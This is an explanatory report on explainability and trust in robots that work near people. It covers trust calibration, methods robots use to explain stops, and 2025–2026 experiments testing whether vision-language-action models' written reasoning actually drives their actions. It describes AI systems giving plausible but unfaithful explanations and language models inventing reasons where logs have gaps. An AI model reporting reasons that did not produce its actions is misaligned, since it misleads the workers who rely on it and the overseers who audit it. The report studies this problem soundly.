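# Explainability and user trust in robots that work alongside people

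## What do explanation, evidence and trust mean when a robot shares work with people?

In robotics, explainability is a robot's ability to communicate the reasons for its decisions to the people around it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from interpretability, which exposes the inner workings of the AI model and needs more detail. Interest in explainability grew as robots began to share spaces with people, and as neural networks replaced control programs that an engineer could read line by line.

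In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) think a good explanation should help people trust a robot less at tasks it does badly. They therefore reject raising users' trust as a goal, although researchers often use it to justify robot explanations. Their point comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have long worried about pilots and plant operators who rely on automation too much or too little.

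### The robots now at work

An embodied system is an AI system that senses and acts in physical space. Robot arms are the most established kind in industry. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports a world stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025. It counts more than 600,000 installations that year and forecasts 655,000 for 2026. The published total does not separate arms that run behind fences from collaborative arms, which manufacturers design to work within a person's reach, so it does not show how many people work beside a robot.

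Mobile robots are easier to count. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (September 2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The federation took these figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true figures are probably higher.

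Humanoids so far do little of the work, despite getting much of the attention. The same release reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were sold in 2025, and most current applications are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), research institutions and AI companies bought many of them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the keenest early buyers, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

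Self-driving cars are the embodied systems that people are most likely to meet by chance, at least in some American cities. Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 4,000 of them in autumn 2026 and sold more than half a million rides a week in 15 large cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

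### How a robot's mistake differs from a chatbot's

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually does harm only after somebody acts on it, and that person can often check it first. A robot can injure someone directly, and injuries can add up even when its safety record is good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures, which show that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That is a large improvement if the comparison is fair, but the rate still implies roughly 180 crashes in which somebody got hurt, whoever caused them.

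A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that even a soft-looking robot can injure someone through speed, inertia, a narrow point of contact or stored elastic energy. The severity of the injury depends partly on where the robot hits the person and whether they can recoil.

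People also have very little time to work out what a robot is about to do. A person beside an assistive arm holding a cup may not be able to tell whether the arm will hand the cup over or set it down, and by the time its motion makes this clear, it can be too late to coordinate. A pause is hard to interpret too, since it might mean caution, yielding, replanning or a breakdown. Pagliarani and colleagues describe these as failures that occur while the robot is doing its task correctly.

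Many of the people at risk never chose to use the robot. A robotaxi passenger ordered the ride, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it hasn't agreed to anything, has had no training and may never have seen one before. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want designers to judge a robot by how well it serves both bystanders and direct users.

### One message in one aisle

A warehouse worker might need to fetch a fallen box from a narrow aisle that forklifts also use. A pallet sticking out near the entrance blocks her view. A mobile robot that has stopped at the mouth of the aisle tells her, "The aisle is clear, you can step in."

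An output is any physical action, answer or report that the system delivers to people. The robot's stop and its message are both outputs. The message contains a description (the aisle is clear) and a permission (you can step in). The worker will act on the permission, and risk injury to her legs, because she believes the description.

The evidence behind the message is whatever the robot observed and inferred to produce it, such as camera frames, laser scans and the labels its software put on objects. This evidence is faulty if it is missing, misread, out of date or irrelevant. For example, the pallet that blocks the worker's view may also block the camera, or the software may label a parked forklift as shelving. The scan may be a minute old or show the neighbouring aisle.

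Irrelevant evidence is easy to overlook because the answer may still be right. If aisles are usually empty, a model with its cameras unplugged could answer "clear" every time and often be correct. A model's blind baseline is its score on visual questions when it gets no images. Researchers need this score to interpret results in embodied question answering (EQA), a test in which an agent moves through a space and answers questions about it, such as whether an aisle is clear.

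Since the output can be correct or incorrect, and the evidence sound or faulty, there are four cases.

| Output | Evidence | What happened | What the worker meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | A fresh scan covers the whole aisle and the software reads it properly. | An empty aisle |
| Correct | Faulty | The pallet hides the far half from the camera, and no forklift happens to be there. | An empty aisle |
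| Incorrect | Sound | The software detects a forklift, but a bug in the message system plays the "clear" announcement. | A forklift |
| Incorrect | Faulty | The pallet hides the far half from the camera, and a forklift is there. | A forklift |

A worker who finds an aisle empty can't tell whether the robot surveyed all of it or only half, and either way she becomes slightly more confident in the robot. An engineer who has only a log of good and bad outcomes can't tell either. The log also doesn't show what to repair after an accident, because a bug in the message system and a blocked camera can both leave a worker facing a forklift. Telling these cases apart requires an audit record, a stored account that links the robot's output to the observations, software version and checks behind it.

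Some cases could fit more than one category in the table. Suppose the scan was complete and correct, but a forklift turned into the aisle three seconds after the message "you can step in." One could call this sound evidence and bad luck, or evidence that had gone out of date. The choice depends on how long the permission was supposed to last, and the message gave no time limit.

### Grounded explanations and faithful explanations

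Suppose the worker asks why she can step in, and the robot answers, "My camera shows no people or vehicles between the racks." This answer should be both grounded and faithful, which are separate properties. An explanation is grounded if the system's observations support the explanation's claims about the world, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the system's output.

If the camera had a full view of the aisle and the aisle was empty, the explanation is grounded. But suppose the software that released the message never used the camera, and sent the message because the night's schedule listed no forklift job for that aisle. The robot's description of the scene is true, but it played no part in the decision. The worker comes to no harm tonight. Next week, a driver takes a forklift into the aisle for a job that isn't on the schedule. The robot sends the same message, and the worker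 steps in because she thinks the robot checks the camera first.

In another version of the story, the message does depend on the camera, and the software mistakes a colleague crouching in dark overalls for a stack of boxes. The robot explains, "I saw only boxes, so I let you in." This explanation is faithful, because the software did register boxes and that led to the message, but it is not grounded, because the images show a man. Even a completely accurate account of the software's reasoning would not have exposed the mistake; somebody would have had to compare the explanation with the images.

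Both defects occur in explanations that language models write for robots. Mazzola and colleagues list hallucination, where the model makes up content, separately from failure to reflect the system's internal reasoning. They worry that such explanations can be convincing but misleading. Fixing one defect may not fix the other. For example, a filter that deletes every sentence the camera doesn't support would still allow the true but irrelevant answer about the empty aisle.

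With some newer robots, it is harder to tell by observation whether an explanation is faithful. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot motions. Some VLAs first write text about the scene and the plan, such as "aisle empty, no forklift, move forward", which researchers call an embodied chain of thought. Because the text comes before the motion, it looks like the cause of the motion, but it may or may not be.

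Being good at a task also doesn't guarantee that a robot can explain it well. Sanneman and Shah describe a robot that classifies objects very well and reports its own accuracy correctly, but poorly explains which factors influenced a classification and where it is likely to make mistakes. They recommend that robots inform people about both kinds of performance. The warehouse worker therefore has to judge separately whether the robot is usually right that an aisle is clear and whether its explanations are reliable.

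### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake, and reliance is actually depending on it. The worker trusts the robot if she is willing to act on what it tells her, and she relies on it when she steps into the aisle.

The distinction goes back to Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that later work on robots borrows from heavily. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place it in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. (Strictly speaking, "willingness" sits closer to the intention than to the attitude. Little hangs on this for robots, as long as nobody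 counts the behaviour itself as trust.)

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability and draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line. Overtrust lies above the line and can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below the line and can lead people to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

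A person can have about the right amount of trust in a robot on average and still trust it too much or too little in particular situations. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. They use functional specificity to mean that trust attaches to particular functions, so a worker might trust the robot to carry boxes but doubt that it can see past a pallet. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes over time and context, so the worker might trust the robot less when its lens is dusty.

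Sanneman and Shah apply this to explanations, using the example of a car that has driven a lot on motorways but little on city streets. Its user needs local calibration, which means knowing where the car does well and where it doesn't. The user also needs a global figure, such as miles between failures, as a starting point for situations that nobody has met yet. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is a global figure. It is useful to a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a pedestrian can't use it to judge whether the car in front of her has noticed her.

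Reliability is a property of the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for the robot's side of the relationship, meaning the extent to which its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, and "trust" for the person's side. Mazzola and colleagues define justified trust as requiring that the robot's actual capabilities meet people's expectations and that the robot communicate enough for people to understand its behaviour. Justified trust is more than calibration, because a worker who has never learned anything about the robot might trust it to the right degree by luck.

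### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

Researchers measure trust mostly by asking people about it. In the studies that Sanneman and Shah review, participants rated on a scale whether they trusted the robot to work on its own, or whether their trust had grown during the experiment. A scale by Hoffman and colleagues focuses on whether users trust the system's outputs and would follow its advice. Researchers can use it before and after an explanation to see how the answers change.

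Researchers can instead watch what people do. Wang and colleagues measured compliance as the number of a participant's decisions that matched the robot's. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest recording how often people intervene and how accurately they anticipate the robot's next move.

People's answers about trust can differ from their behaviour because reliance also depends on other things. Lee and See mention workload, people's confidence in their own ability, and lack of time. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no chance to switch it on. In the warehouse, a worker who doubts the robot may step into the aisle anyway because she is behind on her quota, while a colleague who trusts it completely walks round the other way because it's shorter. Another weakness of compliance as a measure is that it includes people who would have made the same choice if the robot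 had stayed silent.

Lee and See report a result in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour in the way one would expect. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on complacency, meaning their general tendency to trust automation, and then had them monitor a system that sometimes failed. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of the failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, although one would expect the high scorers to miss more. This makes it risky to predict from a questionnaire alone who will be careless. It doesn't discredit trust questionnaires as such, because a general disposition to trust automation is not the same as trust in one particular machine.

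Sanneman and Shah recommend using a trust scale together with a behavioural measure. Even with both, an experimenter can't tell whether trust is calibrated without knowing how reliable the robot was in the same situation. For example, a worker who scores six out of seven for trust and steps into the aisle every time may be sensible or reckless, depending on what the robot could detect past the pallet.

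## How does a robot produce an explanation?

On another night, the mobile robot reaches the same aisle, stops short of the pallet at the entrance and does not give the worker permission to enter. When she asks why, the answer she gets depends on which part of the robot's software produces it. In a typical robot, perception software turns camera and laser data into objects and distances, a planner chooses what to do next, a safety controller can overrule the planner, and motor software carries out the result. Each stage keeps different records, and some stages keep none that a person can read.

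### Answers from a safety rule

Robots mostly announce a safety stop with a light, a warning sound or a short status message, and these signals seldom give the reason. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for construction sites that answers workers' questions using the safety controller's record.

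At each time step $t$, the robot assembles a safety state $S_t$. This contains the worker's position and direction, the robot's own pose, speed and load, the surroundings (such as blocked views and moving equipment), and the current safety limits. The task software proposes an action and the controller checks it against a list of constraints. Each constraint pairs a condition with a behaviour: if a worker is closer than the minimum distance, stop; if visibility confidence is below its minimum, pause. When several constraints are active, a fixed priority order decides between them. The robot then stores a decision trace

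$$D_t = \{S_t, u_t, C_t\}$$

where $u_t$ is the action it took and $C_t$ is the set of active constraints.

The system handles each type of question differently. For "Why did you stop?", it looks up the constraint in $C_t$ that triggered the stop. For "Why didn't you carry on?", it finds the safety limit that carrying on would break. For "What if I step back?", it copies the state, changes the worker's position and reruns the constraint check. The safety limits stay fixed, so a worker can't relax them by asking questions.

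In the paper's main example, a robot carrying a steel beam pauses when a forklift crosses its field of view. It tells a worker that its visibility confidence fell below the threshold because something blocked its view of Zone C. The worker asks if it was the forklift near the column, and the robot confirms that it was. When the worker offers to guide it past by hand, the robot checks that option and agrees to follow if the worker stays within one metre on its right side. In a related example, the robot slows down because its visibility confidence is 0.52, below the minimum of 0.60.

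With the same rule, the warehouse robot could answer, "I stopped because my visibility confidence is 0.52 and I need 0.60." This answer is faithful because it comes from the same record that stopped the robot. It may still be poorly grounded, because a dirty lens could lower the confidence figure just as a pallet does, and the constraint records only that the figure was too low. Hypothetical questions are even harder. To answer a worker who asks, "What if I move the pallet?", the software needs some way to predict how much the view would improve.

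Xu and colleagues have so far shown a rule-based prototype working through a simulated case, without testing it on users or modelling the uncertainty in perception. In their example, the robot asks the worker to stay within one metre, although elsewhere in the paper it stops when a worker comes within 1.5 metres. The priority order may allow this when a person is guiding the robot, but Xu and colleagues don't specify that order.

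*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes TRACE, a framework that keeps similar records. When TRACE detected a worker at 1.5 metres, it selected a stop and logged the reason. Its records also include the alternatives it considered.

### Why this and not that?

The worker may really want to know why the robot stopped instead of entering. Researchers call this a contrastive question. What happened is the "fact", and the alternative she has in mind is the "foil".

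*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a way to answer such questions for robots that run on behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the software runs through repeatedly, from left to right. A sequence node succeeds only if all its children succeed, while a fallback node tries its children in turn until one succeeds. The warehouse robot might have a fallback node with two options: a sequence (check that the aisle is visible, then enter) and a stop action. The visibility check fails, so the sequence fails and the robot stops.

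To explain a decision, the software builds a graph of causes from the tree and from engineers' knowledge of which variables affect which. It then loads a stored snapshot of the decision, changes a variable and recalculates what the robot would have done. Any change that leads to the alternative the person asked about becomes an explanation: "I stopped because visibility was 0.52. At 0.60 or above, I would have gone in."

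Love and colleagues tested this in simulation. They changed one variable at the start of a run, found the first resulting difference in behaviour and had the software explain it. The list of explanations included the true cause in all 687 usable runs with randomly generated trees, and in all 196 with a simulated robot that leads memory exercises. This is less surprising given that the method assumes the robot and its surroundings are deterministic, and reruns the same functions that produced the behaviour. The results show that the search works under these assumptions, but a real robot has noisy sensors.

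The search can also miss causes that engineers left out. If nobody recorded that pallets affect visibility, no explanation will mention the pallet. The search can return too many explanations as well. In the memory exercise, it returned about 10 on average and as many as 37, so the system then has to choose which ones the worker hears.

### Explaining only the difference

In model reconciliation, the robot compares its own model of the situation with its estimate of the person's model and explains only what differs. For example, it doesn't need to tell a worker about a pallet she can see. The robot looks for the smallest change that brings the person's model close enough to its own. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) traces the method to a 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues.

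In the warehouse, the robot's model and the worker's model might both contain the pallet and the rule that the robot needs a full view before it enters. The worker can see over the pallet if she stands on tiptoe, and she assumes that the robot can see over it too. In her model, the robot should go in. Adding one fact to her model changes that conclusion, so the robot says only, "My camera is too low to see over the pallet."

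The difficulty is obtaining the person's model. Much of the early work assumed that the robot already had it and focused on showing people why a plan was optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete decisions with continuous quantities such as speed, optimal planning is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

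Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, get round this by treating the user's question as evidence of what she believes. They worked with a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the apple?" presumably thinks that the robot knows about apples, has located this one and is able to grasp it. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in four steps:

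1. It checks whether the object is in the robot's database.
2. It checks whether the robot can in fact perform the action now, in which case there is nothing to reconcile.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the current scene.
4. It looks for a missing precondition that blocks the action. If it finds none, it concludes that the robot has never learned the action.

The search stops as soon as it finds an answer. In a warehouse version, the question "Why can't you go in?" would take the search to its last step, where it would report that the robot can't see the whole aisle.

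Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each on a digital copy of the robot. The explanations were correct every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, but only 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Many of these errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", a kitchen cabinet's product name that the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an IKEA bag. Accuracy rose to 92% after the researchers added a dictionary of these names. A vision-language model that had the camera image but none of the robot's records did considerably worse on all the tests. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

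Reconciliation can also let the user correct the robot. If the arm refuses a task because it believes that the microwave is closed, the user can reply "But the microwave is open!", and the software overwrites the robot's belief. This is useful when the robot has misread the scene, but it would be dangerous in the aisle, where a worker might insist that the way is clear although the pallet blocks her view too. A warehouse would need to restrict which beliefs a user can overwrite.

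All explanations of this kind also depend on how symbols such as "aisle visible" connect to the sensors. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), experts typically write these connections by hand for each robot and planning system. If an engineer defined "aisle visible" as "nothing within two metres of the camera", the robot could faithfully report that the aisle was visible, but the worker would take this to mean much more.

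### Accounts written from logs

Robots also keep logs, which can include events that no safety rule covers. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), early systems turned these logs into words by filling in sentences using grammar rules, and later ones used a neural network trained on simulated robot histories. Newer systems store the robot's past as text and use a large language model to search it and answer questions.

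*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to explain how a home robot navigates. The software removes repetitive and irrelevant log entries and gives the rest to a language model, along with examples of failures that the logs can reveal. The paper also describes an earlier system, REFLECT, which combines the robot's plan with camera and audio data. REFLECT checks whether each step succeeded, then prompts a language model to look for a fault in the execution or the plan.

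A log contains only what engineers decided to record. The warehouse log might show that the robot paused at 02:14 but leave out the visibility figure. A language model could fill the gap with a likely reason, such as "I paused because a person was in my way", and the worker couldn't tell that it was a guess.

The behaviour-tree study by Love and colleagues shows that language models can give wrong reasons even with complete records. Love and colleagues gave two models the tree, the rules of the environment, the stored history and examples of correct explanations. The smaller model, phi4, found the true cause in 6% of runs when it had to give a single reason and in 20% when it could give several. The larger model, deepseek-r1:32b, found it in 45% and 53%. In 188 of 190 runs, phi4's single reason named a variable that didn't exist.

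The comparison is a little unfair because the causal search could return dozens of reasons, while a model with the single-reason prompt could give only one. But even when the researchers counted any reason on the search's list as correct, deepseek's single reasons matched only 59% of the time. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do much better, though a robot that has to run its software on board may not be able to use them.

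It is safer to determine the facts with logic and use the language model only to reword them. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, where a person and a robot arm together inspected trays of 12 computer-drive cases. They recorded 18 runs in an ontology, a structured vocabulary with logical rules, and used it to compare the runs by duration, number of tasks and how often the robot was unsure. The most detailed comparisons averaged 1,789 words, and a language model cut them to 132.

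The short versions scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula, but the check that they kept the original meaning was weak. It compared how often each word appeared before and after shortening and ignored word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would count as a perfect match.

### Text written before the action

Some VLAs produce an explanation as part of choosing an action. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the method. They started with OpenVLA, an open-source model that expresses each action as seven tokens, the small units in which language models produce output. They then trained it to write text first, in this order:

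1. the task in its own words
2. a plan
3. the current subtask
4. a simple movement, such as "move left"
5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the names and positions of the objects in the image

A robot can produce an explanation by generating text before its action tokens. For example, a warehouse robot might write "Task: cross the aisle. Subtask: check the entrance. Move: stop. Objects: pallet", and then output a command for zero speed.

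The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If $I$ is the image, $T$ the instruction, $c$ the text and $a$ the action, then

$$P(c, a \mid I, T) = P(c \mid I, T)\; P(a \mid c, I, T)$$

The important term is the last one, which includes the text $c$, so the text can influence the action. But the term also includes the image and the instruction, so the model could work out the action from those and largely ignore its own text. Only experiments on the finished model can show how much it ignores the text.

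The training data is another reason for caution. Zawalski and colleagues used 60,000 demonstrations in which people operated a robot arm remotely. Nobody had recorded the operators' reasons, so software described each scene, located the objects and converted the recorded movements into stock phrases. Google's Gemini 1.0 model then wrote a plan and a short justification for each step, working from a record of how the arm had already moved.

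*HALO* (2026) uses a similar procedure. It prompts a model to describe the robot's "internal decision-making logic" in the first person, based on logged arm movements. The model is also instructed not to claim that a subtask has started while the arm is idle. This keeps the text consistent with the movement, but it can't recover why the operator moved the arm that way. A VLA trained on such data therefore learns to write plausible reasons, which may not be the operator's actual reasons.

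Developers have a reason to use this text even if nobody reads it. In Zawalski and colleagues' tests, it raised OpenVLA's success rate on difficult tasks by 28 percentage points. But it also slows the model, which has to produce about 350 tokens per step instead of seven. Developers can reduce the delay by keeping the plan for several steps and updating only the rest of the text, but the plan may then be out of date. For example, the warehouse robot's plan could still describe a clear aisle after a forklift has driven in.

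Several 2026 models shorten the text or give it a longer memory:

- *CoTinyVLA* (2026) writes a plan once per task. Before each short run of movements, it fills in three fields: the current phase, the state of the gripper and the next action.
- *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) writes about the task, then the image, then the robot's motion. The part of the network that produces movement receives the internal numerical states behind this text instead of the words, so a person reading the words sees only part of what was passed on.
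- *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a written record of completed and pending steps. After a failed grasp, the model can note that it doesn't have the object, and this note feeds into its next decision.

In *ThinkAct* (2025), the reasoning model passes its plan to a separate action model as numbers instead of words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) go further in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, with a model that reasons only in numerical vectors and never turns them into words. They argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because one sentence may have to cover many motions. Their model improved average success on subtasks by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another, compared with a strong existing VLA. If such results hold up, developers may have to choose between better performance and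 reasoning that the worker could read.

### Pictures, lights and movement

A person walking past a robot may have no time to ask a question or read an answer. Visual signals are faster, though they usually convey less.

A heatmap colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced a vision model's output. In the warehouse it might highlight the pallet, without showing what the model identified the pallet as or why it led to a stop. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) describes a mobile robot that puts this information into words. A language model receives a caption of the camera image and a summary of the heatmap, and writes one sentence. The model is prompted to finish with "a random suitable rerouting phrase", so it makes up that part of the sentence. The worker might hear "I see a pallet, so I'll go round to the left" when the planner has no such route.

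*CoT-VLA* (2025) generates an image of how the scene should look a short time later, then predicts the movements needed to produce that scene. A screen could show this image to people nearby. They would need to know that it shows a goal, because the model could generate an image of an empty aisle that no camera had captured.

A robot can also project its planned path onto the floor. This is straightforward if a separate planner has already computed the path, but many VLAs output only the next few movements, so they have no long route to display. The projected line would end at the entrance to the aisle, and the worker would learn that the robot wasn't going in, but not why. She would learn even less from a red light, which might also mean a breakdown.

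A robot's movement can reveal its intentions. Mazzola and colleagues, following Dragan and colleagues (2013), distinguish legible motion, which helps an observer work out the robot's goal, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. If two aisles lie side by side, a robot moving predictably toward the left one might take the shortest path, which at first looks the same for both aisles. A robot moving legibly would swing left early, even if that made the journey slightly longer. It could slow down well before the entrance to show that it intends to stop, though the worker might still read this as an invitation to go first.

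### The same stop, explained in different ways

The table shows what the worker might get from each method when the robot stops at the aisle.

| Method | What she might get | What it draws on | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-rule record | "My visibility confidence is 0.52 and I need 0.60." | The safety state, limits and active constraints | A dirty lens caused the low figure, and she blames the pallet. |
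| Contrastive search | "At 0.60 or above, I would have gone in." | The control logic, stored states and known causes | Engineers left out a cause. |
| Model reconciliation | "My camera is too low to see over the pallet." | The robot's model and an estimate of hers | The estimate is wrong, and she knew this already. |
| Language model reading logs | "I paused because a person was in my way." | Whatever the software logged | The log has a gap, and the model fills it with a guess. |
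| Embodied chain of thought | "Pallet at entrance. Move: stop." | The image, the instruction and patterns from training | The text is old, or had little effect on the action. |
| Heatmap | A camera image with the pallet highlighted | The vision model and its input | She can't tell why the pallet mattered. |
| Projected path | A line that ends at the entrance | The planner's route | The projector shows an old route. |
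| Light | A red light | The stop signal | She thinks that the robot has broken down. |
| Legible motion | The robot slows down early | The robot's goal | She thinks that it is letting her go first. |

A robot that uses several of these methods needs a way to choose between them. In HEXAR, Love and colleagues gave a home robot five explainers, one for each part of its software. If a part has failed, the system uses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks one based on the question. The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives, including a single language model for the whole robot, in 180 combinations of situation and question. They report that HEXAR was faster, identified the root cause more often and gave explanations with fewer false statements.

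The warehouse stop would be a hard case for this design. Nothing failed, since the robot paused as its safety rule required, so the choice of explainer would depend on how the worker phrased her question. If she asked "Why didn't you go in?", the system could send the question to the task planner, which had told the robot to enter and has no record of the visibility limit.

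## Do a robot's stated reasons match what drives its actions?

If a robot running a vision-language-action model writes "pallet at entrance, stop" and then stops, the words may have caused the stop or merely accompanied it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which makes the robot perform better, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action. A robot's text can be functional without being faithful. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that the text has some effect on the action, often less than a reader would assume, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

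Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether models that drive better also give better reasons. They used Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Developers typically first train such models to imitate recorded drives and written annotations. They then use reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards the model for planning a path close to the one an expert driver took. This reward affects the text only indirectly, so the driving can improve while the text stays bad.

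The researchers ran versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator compared both versions' texts with the camera image and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its text was also better, but it sometimes improved when neither text fitted the scene or when the earlier version's text was better.

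Foutter and colleagues call the link between the text and the driving inconclusive. The 200 samples leave few in each group. Even with more samples, this kind of comparison couldn't show that one causes the other, because the same round of training could improve the text and the driving separately.

### What would a faithful chain look like?

Foutter and colleagues break the model's work into a sequence of steps. The model receives an observation $o$, the camera images and the car's own state. It writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a chosen manoeuvre $z_3$ with one label for speed and one for direction. Finally, it outputs a trajectory $a$ of 24 points covering the next six seconds.

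In the warehouse, the scene description might be "A pallet covers half the entrance." The justification would be "I can't see the far half of the aisle, so I shouldn't enter." The manoeuvre would be "stop", and the trajectory would keep the robot where it is.

An ordinary VLA can draw on the image at every step. A faithful chain in Foutter and colleagues' sense is much stricter, because each step depends only on the step just before it:

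$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The image appears only in the first term, so anything in it that matters to the movement has to pass through the words.

This leads to a test. An experimenter overwrites one step by hand, lets the model continue from there, and sees whether the action follows. For the last written step, a faithful model should satisfy

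$$p(a \mid do(z_3 = z_3'), o, z_1, z_2) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter set the value. If the model chose "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right", the trajectory should turn right, with nothing left over from the original image pulling it back into the lane. If the experimenter overwrites the scene description instead, the justification and manoeuvre should change as well. A model that passes every such test is mechanistically faithful. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker property, which researchers can assess by reading the model's outputs without changing anything.

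A strict standard of faithfulness, under which the text alone determines the action, is too demanding. The words "turn right" don't describe the curve of the kerb, so a car that steered from them alone couldn't stay on the road. The standard would also be dangerous. If someone overwrote a robot's scene description with "the entrance is clear", a perfectly faithful robot would drive into the aisle without looking, even with a forklift in front of it. A direct connection from the camera to the brakes makes a robot safer but its text less faithful. It seems more useful to ask how much the text influences the action, and for which decisions.

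What a test shows also depends on how the experimenter edits the robot's text. If the robot still stops after the text is deleted, it may normally use the text but have relied on the image because the text was missing. If it still stops when the text is changed to "move forward", the text wasn't determining its action.

### Rewriting a robot arm's reasoning

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movement steps. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The arm attempted ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 attempts for each combination.

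| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

The comparison between the bottom two rows is the most informative. The arm received the same wrong instruction in both, and all ten goals were possible in the scene, so only the inserted text could indicate the right one. Success rose on every task, by an average of 47.8 percentage points, so the text clearly influenced the arm's actions.

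But the correct text helped less than the researchers had expected. Before the run, they predicted that it would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success remained 38 points below normal. The wrong instruction may have kept misdirecting the arm, or the model may have handled two contradictory texts poorly.

Trinh and colleagues also replayed five attempts at turning on the stove after swapping object names in the robot's reasoning. In one, the edited reasoning called for turning the knob on the cream cheese, and the arm never touched the stove's knob. The arm failed in the two attempts where the swapped-in object was on the table and succeeded in the three where it wasn't, perhaps because there was nothing else to reach for. Five attempts are too few to confirm this pattern.

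The effect also depended on how much the arm needed language to identify its goal. The ten tasks form one of four groups in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In an earlier run across all four groups, swapping names in the reasoning lowered the score by 19.3 points in this group, where every task uses the same scene and the goal is specified only in words. The drop was between 3.2 and 6.2 points in the other groups, where the scene or the fixed type of task largely determines the goal.

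In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and got a seemingly opposite result. They used a harder version of LIBERO with altered lighting, textures and distracting objects, and repeated the same 100 attempts with different edits to the reasoning text. The arm succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own reasoning, 87% with the object names changed, and 91% with the intended action reversed, so that "grasp" became "release". It succeeded in 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. None of these differences was statistically significant.

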